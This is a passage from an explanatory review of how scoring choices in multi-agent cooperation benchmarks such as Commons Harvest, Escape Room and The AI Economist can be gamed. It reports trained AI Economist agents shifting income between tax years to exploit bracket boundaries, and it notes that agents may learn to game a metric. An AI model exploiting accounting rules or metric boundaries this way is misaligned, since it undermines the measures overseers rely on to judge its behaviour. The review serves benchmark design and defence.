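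In games that eliminate agents, code that averages over whoever is left could easily leave the eliminated agents out of the score by accident. Melting Pot's focal-only scores leave out other players by design, but dropping eliminated agents to improve a score is only a possibility in the studies discussed here, and two of the studies prevent it. Kumar and colleagues divide the number of survivors by the original six agents. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulate language-model agents that share a fish stock and starve if their savings fall below zero. They stop counting survival time at the first death, so a group can't improve its score by letting some members starve to leave more fish for the rest.

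Under that rule, survival time alone doesn't show whether a group emptied the lake or fished too little, because both end the run early. Groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms sometimes fished so little that they starved, even though fish were plentiful.

Changing the number of agents from the start can have an even larger effect. In Escape Room, the best possible per-capita return falls from 4.5 with two agents to 2.67 with three. The benevolent agents that used estimates to adjust credit reached the full optimum with two agents, 93 per cent of it with five and none of it with twelve. In Commons Harvest, the two methods that harvested 744 and 657 apples with seven agents averaged −1,720 and −2,268 with nine, although Mohamed and colleagues had chosen the methods' settings separately for each group size. Mohamed and colleagues report several group sizes, but a developer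 who reported only one could make these methods look excellent or disastrous under almost any aggregate.

### Choosing the accounting period

*The AI Economist* provides the clearest case of trained agents exploiting an accounting boundary. Its simulation runs for ten tax years of 100 steps each, and agents pay tax on what they earn in each year. High earners learned to shift work between years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets, and they paid less tax than if they had spread the same income evenly across the years.

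Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on everything else. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 a year, or 128 altogether. If it earns all 320 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 80. The tax schedules that the AI planner learned also had their highest rates on middle incomes. The agents didn't bunch their income this way under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where rates keep rising with income, so bunching would raise their tax.

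These agents were avoiding tax, not trying to raise the planner's welfare score, and the planner still achieved higher welfare than the other tax policies. But a benchmark that scores each period separately has similar boundaries. Dividing a run into different periods doesn't change its total, but it can change the minimum, Nash welfare, the Gini-adjusted total and the largest gap. This is why agents that take turns in Escape Room score well over many episodes but poorly in each one.

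The length of the run affects the total too. Selfish agents in Commons Harvest ate their apples at step 46 on average, and the most productive group at step 349, so making episodes much shorter would help the selfish agents. Gupta and colleagues measure efficiency as the harvest divided by the largest sustainable harvest, averaged over rounds. With a stock of 100 fish that grows at a rate of 0.2, the largest sustainable harvest is 5 per round. If a group takes all 100 fish at once, its efficiency is 20 averaged over that round alone and 0.4 averaged over 50 rounds. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 1 as a warning of collapse, but a developer who assumed that higher was better could end up rewarding collapse.

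Training time can also matter. When Mohamed and colleagues doubled it for agents with memory and a limited view of Commons Harvest, only the benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving. At the fairer of their two settings, their poorest agent ended up better off than the poorest agent in any group that relied on estimates, which reversed the usual pattern.

Designers also have to decide which transfers to count. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) notes that an earlier study measured fairness on rewards plus gifts between agents, whereas its own results use individual rewards only. If each of S's three richer agents gave 12 apples to the fourth, counting the gifts would change the returns to 38, 38, 38 and 37. The total would stay at 151, but the minimum would rise from 1 to 37 and Nash welfare from 18.8 to 37.7. Leaving gifts out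 measures what agents earned, and counting them measures what agents ended up with. Either method is defensible, but it is not defensible to try both and report only the more flattering result.

### Defences and what they cost

Held-out runs are the standard protection against choosing settings that scored well by luck. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) combines them with a significance test, because a rising score may only mean that agents have learned to game the metric or to agree with one another. These runs take more computing. Mohamed and colleagues needed eight extra training runs for each chosen setting. Held-out runs also don't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. All the figures in the Commons Harvest table come from new runs, and the control still ranked first on Nash welfare.

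A control without social preferences exposed that problem, but training it took another set of runs. The comparison doesn't explain why the control did well. The control's agents harvested 43 per cent more than ordinary selfish agents and ate their apples later, so rescaling an agent's own reward can apparently produce some restraint by itself.

Designers can limit their own freedom to adjust the score by publishing the aggregate, reference points, group sizes and episode lengths before anyone submits an agent, but they then have to keep any mistakes they made. For example, when entries in the Melting Pot contest scored above 1, the top of its scale, extending the scale would have meant recalculating every earlier result, while keeping it meant that 1 no longer represented the best known performance.

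Rotating agents through the roles stops an entry from doing well just because it started in a good position. The benchmark has to record each agent's return in each role, or averaging over the rotation will hide fixed roles. Getting the agents to share a low-return role themselves loses more of the total return. With a ledger of past returns, groups in Escape Room reached between 69 and 80 per cent of the best total. Mohamed and colleagues tried letting agents act on their own standing in the ledger and giving them all one accurate ledger, but neither recovered the lost return.

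In Clean Up, where cleaning is continuous work, the ledger hardly helped. The best of 24 settings raised Nash welfare from 227 to 249, which is within the variation between runs. The four strongest settings cut the harvest from 1,551 apples to between 481 and 830 and did not help the poorest agent.

A measure that the developer didn't tune on can reveal problems that the main score doesn't show. For example, the total can reveal levelling down, and the minimum can reveal a monopoly. In Commons Harvest, the average step at which agents ate apples shows that the groups tuned for Nash welfare were no more restrained than selfish ones. This works only until developers start tuning on that measure too. A designer can keep the measure secret, but then entrants can't check their results or learn from them. The designer can avoid this by publishing the measure after each round and choosing a new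 one for the next, though this makes the rounds harder to compare.
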